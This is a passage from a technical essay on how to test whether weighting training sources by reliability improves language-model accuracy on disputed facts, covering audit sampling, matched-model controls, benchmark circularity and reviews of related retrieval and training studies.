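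Checking 43 claims from each of ten local newspapers would give the 430 needed to compare them as a group with another group. But the average can hide an unreliable paper. If nine of the papers are 95% accurate and the tenth invents half its stories, the group's average is still 90.5%. Pooling therefore works only if the papers are about equally accurate, or if the developer only needs to know whether the weight suits the group as a whole.

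Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats the group's average as if it were a number of extra claims from each source. Suppose the group is 90% accurate, the average counts as 50 claims, and one paper got 15 of its 20 sampled claims right. Its estimated accuracy is

(15 + 0.9 × 50) / (20 + 50) = 86%

The paper's own record of 75% lowers the estimate only slightly, because 20 claims are weak evidence. The weight given to the group's average should depend on how widely its members differ, which the audit can estimate from the spread of their results.

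### Disputed claims need their own sample

A source's weight matters most when other sources disagree with it, but a random sample of its claims contains few disputed ones. If others dispute 5% of what a source says, a random sample of 430 claims would include only about 22 disputed ones. The auditor could then estimate how often the source is right in disputes only to within about 21 percentage points.

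A source-weighted objective can be tested on a separate random sample of disputed claims. About 190 claims would be enough to distinguish a source that is right in 60% of its disputes from one that is right in half. This is a much better use of money than measuring overall accuracy to the nearest percentage point, because the formula for the weighted loss depends on how often a source is right in disputes.

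### Training matched models

Even perfect weights might fail to improve a model. To find out, a developer could train several models that differ only in their source weights:

- Uniform weights treat every source equally.
- Authority-based weights follow an outside sign of standing, such as expert ratings.
- Estimated weights follow the audit or truth discovery.
- Inverted weights reverse the authority ranking, so that the source with the highest weight gets the lowest.
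- Shuffled weights use the same numbers as the authority-based weights but assign them to sources at random.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Authority-based and uniform | The full effect of the policy, including side effects of uneven weights |
| Shuffled and uniform | The effect of uneven weights alone |
| Authority-based and shuffled | The effect of choosing these particular sources |
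| Authority-based and inverted | Whether accuracy depends on the direction of the ranking |
| Estimated and authority-based | What checking claims adds to reputation |

Without the shuffled weights, a developer could mistake a side effect of repetition for a benefit of weighting by authority. Repeating some texts 20 times changes what a small model memorises, whichever texts they are. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, training a model on a random selection of its own claims produced part of the gain in accuracy, and choosing the claims well produced the rest. A test of source weighting should include several shuffles, because one might resemble the authority ranking by chance.

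The claims used to estimate the weights should also be kept separate from those used to test the models, because reusing them would give the estimated weights an unfair advantage. Chandra and colleagues avoided a related problem by keeping every source in their training set out of their test set. Here, the sources have to appear in both stages, but the claims can differ.

### Keeping the topics the same

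Favouring authorities also changes the mix of topics a model is trained on. Journals cover science, so weighting them more heavily gives science a larger share of the training signal, and the model may do better on science questions even if journals are no more accurate than other sources.

This side effect can be large. *Organize the Web* (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on web text with different mixtures of topics and formats, such as tutorials or news articles. A mixture designed to help on two benchmarks raised accuracy on one of them, MMLU, from 30.3% to 32.7%. It also raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that wasn't a target, from 62.2% to 69.7%. If a developer had achieved these gains by favouring journals, they might have attributed them to the journals' reliability.

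To prevent this, the program can rescale the weights within each topic. If a topic has nₜ texts, and source s supplies nₛ of them at weight wₛ, the program multiplies every weight in the topic by

nₜ / Σₛ wₛ nₛ

With 900 texts at a weight of 1 and 100 at a weight of 20, this factor is 1,000/2,900, so the weights become 0.34 and 6.9. High-authority texts still count 20 times as much as the others, but the topic as a whole counts no more than before. Applying the same correction within each format would keep encyclopedias from gaining an advantage just because they resemble exam answers.

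Every model should also train on the same number of tokens with the same settings, and each set of source weights should be tested in several runs from different random starting points. Five sets with four runs each would need 20 models, which is manageable. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) describes training 50 models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including versions with six different mixtures of sources. Models this small don't know many obscure facts, so the test questions would have to concern claims that appear fairly often in the training text.

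### Scoring the models where sources disagree

Most questions on a general benchmark have undisputed answers, which source weights hardly affect. Imagine 1,000 disputed questions with two possible answers each, where the authority is right on 700. A model with uniform weights gives the authority's answer half the time, and one with authority-based weights gives it 80% of the time:

| Questions | Accuracy with uniform weights | Accuracy with authority-based weights |
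|---|---|---|
| 700 where the authority is right | 50% | 80% |
| 300 where the authority is wrong | 50% | 20% |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 62% |

The weights produce a real overall gain of 12 points, but they also make the model much worse on 300 questions. On a general benchmark where only 5% of questions are disputed, the gain would shrink to 0.6 points, too small to detect with TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The test therefore needs a large set of disputed claims and separate results for the two groups. Cases where a minority source was right deserve special attention because a model can't get them right by following either authority or the majority.

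Some of these claims should also sound false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that shows a model claims that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then asks about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that has only learned what sounds true does badly. Performance on this test rose and fell during training instead of improving steadily, so comparing two models at a single point in training could be misleading. Testing them at several points would be safer.

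The test should measure coverage, the share of questions the model answers, as well as accuracy, because a model could raise its accuracy by declining hard questions. It should also measure calibration with a proper scoring rule, because heavy weights can make a model too sure of the authority's answer. In the ambulance example, with 100 official texts against 900 others, a weight of 81 leads the best-fitting model to give the official answer a probability of 90%. If officials are right in only 70% of such disputes, the model is overconfident. A weight of 21 would give the right figure, since 2,100/3,000 is 70%. An audit of disputed claims could therefore help determine how large a weight should be, as well as which sources should get it.

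### Why one wrong answer isn't enough for comparison

Many tests compare the probability a model gives to the right answer with the probability it gives to one wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows why this can mislead. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a mistake that could take about 12 forms. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong form about 4%. It would rate the correct solution as more likely than any single wrong form, even though it would give a wrong solution half the time.

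Krestnikov's alternative is to add up all the wrong forms:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(each wrong form)]

A model without a preference now scores 50%. The largest model in Krestnikov's main experiment, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of single comparisons, but the correct share was 59.0%. When all the mistakes followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and he attributes most of the shortfall below 50% to the length of the solutions. So ordinary training did not protect against these consistent mistakes. This is a problem for source weighting too, because an official error that hundreds of sites copy is very consistent.

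Source weights change the score that shows no preference. If official texts have a weight of 20 in the ambulance example, a model that only follows the weighted frequencies gives the official answer a 69% share. That result would show that the weights had worked as intended, but not that the model had learned anything more about which source to believe.

### Benchmarks that reward agreement

The biggest risk is circularity. If a benchmark takes its answers from the favoured sources, giving those sources more weight will raise the score whether or not they are right.

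Suppose the favoured source is right in 60% of its disputes, and a benchmark of disputed questions treats that source's answers as correct. A model that always repeats the source scores 100%, although only 60% of its answers are true, while a model that always gives the true answer scores 60%. The benchmark ranks the two models in the wrong order, and adding more questions scored the same way wouldn't fix this.

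Real benchmarks can have a milder form of this problem. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a system that writes encyclopedia articles from a model's memory, then has another model compare each claim with Wikipedia and label it true, false or unverifiable. This is a reasonable way to find invented details. But if it were used to test whether extra training weight on Wikipedia improves accuracy, it would reward a model for repeating Wikipedia's mistakes and for avoiding subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover. TruthfulQA would have the same weakness, because most of its reference answers came from Wikipedia.

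The judges can also make the test circular. A language model that learned from the favoured sources may accept their errors, and so may a human annotator who looks everything up in them. The labels therefore have to be based on evidence from elsewhere, and checking whether they cite the favoured sources is not enough.

One way to test a source-weighted objective is to use invented facts. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an artificial internet for testing AI agents, in which researchers set each website's credibility. The less credible sites score between 0.1 and 0.4, and the others between 0.6 and 0.9. The number of articles a site publishes is independent of its credibility, so an agent can't succeed by trusting the sites that publish the most. The same design could supply training text for matched models. Researchers would know the true answer to every question, but they wouldn't learn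 how often real authorities are right.

### Labels from later evidence

For real claims, a developer can wait for evidence that didn't exist when the training text was collected, then use it to label the claims as true or false. The model can't have memorised these labels, and they can contradict every source in the text.

| Later evidence | Claims it can settle | Main selection bias |
|---|---|---|
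| Events | Forecasts, plans and promises | Favours short-term questions with a clear public outcome |
| Replications | Experimental findings | Favours studies that are famous, surprising or cheap to repeat |
| New measurements | Prices, quantities and physical properties | Favours what is easy to measure now, and excludes most history |
| Retractions | Published findings | Reveals errors but never confirms a correct claim |
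| Official corrections | Statistics, fees and news reports | Favours errors that a source is willing to admit |

A test that uses retractions carelessly can produce almost any result. If it included only retracted papers, the journal would nearly always be wrong, so the inverted weights would probably score better. Prominent journals may also have more retractions because more people check their papers. Journals sometimes retract a paper for misconduct even though its main claim is true. A fair test would match each retraction with similar claims that later evidence confirmed, in about the proportions the audit found.

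Corrections create a different distortion, because a newspaper that corrects every mistake can look less accurate than one that never corrects anything. A correction is still convincing evidence that the original claim was wrong, since the source is admitting its own error, but the number of corrections doesn't show how often the source makes errors.

Events seem the most independent kind of evidence, but authorities often record them. For example, a statistics office announces whether inflation passed 3%, and if that office is also one of the favoured sources, the test is again partly circular. Measurements have less of this problem because a developer can pay for them directly, but they settle few of the interesting disputes.

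Researchers should report results separately for each kind of evidence, because each has a different bias. Selection bias would be a likely explanation if authority-based weights helped only on official corrections, but an unlikely one if they helped on events, replications and measurements alike.

For the test to be fair, the developer also has to fix the weights before seeing the later evidence. The right answer must have appeared somewhere in the training text, because no weighting can recover a fact that every source missed. Claims that every source got wrong are still useful for testing calibration, since a good model would at least be less sure of them.

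Labels also need checking after the test. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) examined 50 apparent errors by a program that detects conflicting evidence and traced 28 to incorrect or outdated labels in the datasets. If ordinary labels are that unreliable on hard cases, a small gain from source weighting could easily be noise. But developers shouldn't recheck only the questions their preferred model got wrong, because every correction would raise its score.

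### Tests that weight sources at retrieval

The closest existing tests apply source weights when a system looks up documents to answer a question. They don't change how the model was trained, so they take much less compute but provide little evidence about what a model would remember if it were trained with those weights.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* has the closest comparison to a test with matched models. The researchers created as many as nine artificial sources with known reliability and compared equal weights, weights estimated from agreement among the sources, and weights based on true reliability. The estimated weights did about as well as the true ones. In one example, two unreliable sources said that the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* would return in November 2018, and one reliable source correctly said November 2017. A majority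 vote chose 2018, but the weighted vote chose 2017.

In a harder test, each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Equal weights did much worse once more than four of the nine sources were unreliable, while the estimated weights held up fairly well. The results are encouraging for truth discovery, but the researchers generated the misinformation themselves. Real sources copy each other, which makes their reliability much harder to estimate.

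Liu and colleagues tested whether judging documents' trustworthiness improves accuracy on TruthfulQA. A model first answers with the help of ten documents from Google. A program then finds claims that some documents support and others contradict, and the model answers again. This raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 82.60% to 85.03%. Asking a model to assess each document's trustworthiness before the second answer raised it to 85.19%. The extra 0.16 points are about one more right answer per 600 questions, far too few to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

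One of their failures shows what a better test should look for. A model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but changed its answer because several documents that seemed authoritative said that chewing it was illegal. Giving such documents more weight could have made this error more likely.

The July 2026 study by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon is even further from a test of truth. Its main result is a rise from 48% to 72% in suitable documents, but a document counts as suitable if it is on the right topic, whether or not its claims are accurate. A separate test counted how often the system retrieved the ten deliberately misleading documents among the 120. Across ten questions, these documents appeared in the top five results 16 times without source weights and 14 times with them. The weights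 increased the number on two questions.

The researchers chose the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for text written by AI. They also state a narrow threat model, in which every misleading document is labeled as a low-credibility type. When they gave misleading documents labels for more credible types, the system suppressed them less effectively. They ran no significance test and describe the results as exploratory.

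Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave source reputation a minor role in *MIRAGE*. Their program scores a claim mainly by how many other retrieved passages support it, with small additions for the website's reputation and the passage's relevance. If the passages contradict each other too much or come from too few websites, the model answers from memory instead. When half the passages contained planted errors, GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score rose from 54% to 83%.

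That gain doesn't show that reputation helped, because none of the main ablations removed reputation alone. The planted errors also suited the method, because GPT-4o-mini corrupted each passage separately, so the errors would often have contradicted each other. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy.

All these systems could get better results by making a model quicker to accept whatever it is shown. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes ruling this out by presenting the same question with a genuine update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, then counting justified and unjustified changes of answer separately. The test would also vary a source's authority independently of how persuasive its writing is. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports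 a related experiment that combined true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. In all seven models tested, hallucination was most common for true claims with invented citations, which a test limited to false claims would have missed.

### The nearest tests during training

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained otherwise identical language models with different source weights and compared their accuracy on disputed facts. The closest is probably *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026), which gave a model labels for its sources without changing the sources' weights.

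They began with the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model that Gao and colleagues had trained with web addresses, and trained it on another eight billion tokens. A separate language model, Qwen-3-4B, labelled each document by type of source (such as academic, government or personal), type of content and how quickly its information goes out of date. One control model trained on the same text without labels, and another on text that a quality classifier had selected. The results on TruthfulQA were:

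| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| Text without labels | 35.2% |
| The better-scoring half of the text | 35.5% |
| Text with labels | 36.6% |
| Text with labels, plus a suitable label before each test question | 40.4% |

Each score has about 1.7 points of sampling error, so only the last result is clearly more than noise. Li and colleagues chose the label to suit the benchmark, and it described more than the source, so the gain may have come partly from matching the style of the questions. A version they trained without source labels averaged 53.43% across ten general benchmarks, compared with 53.48% for the full version, so labeling the type of source made almost no difference on those benchmarks.

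Li and colleagues' setup would suit a test of source weights. They used four graphics processors, so a university group should be able to afford to continue training an existing model with uniform, authority-based, estimated, inverted and shuffled weights. But the model would already have learned most of its facts from text without source weights, so a small effect wouldn't rule out a larger one in full pretraining.
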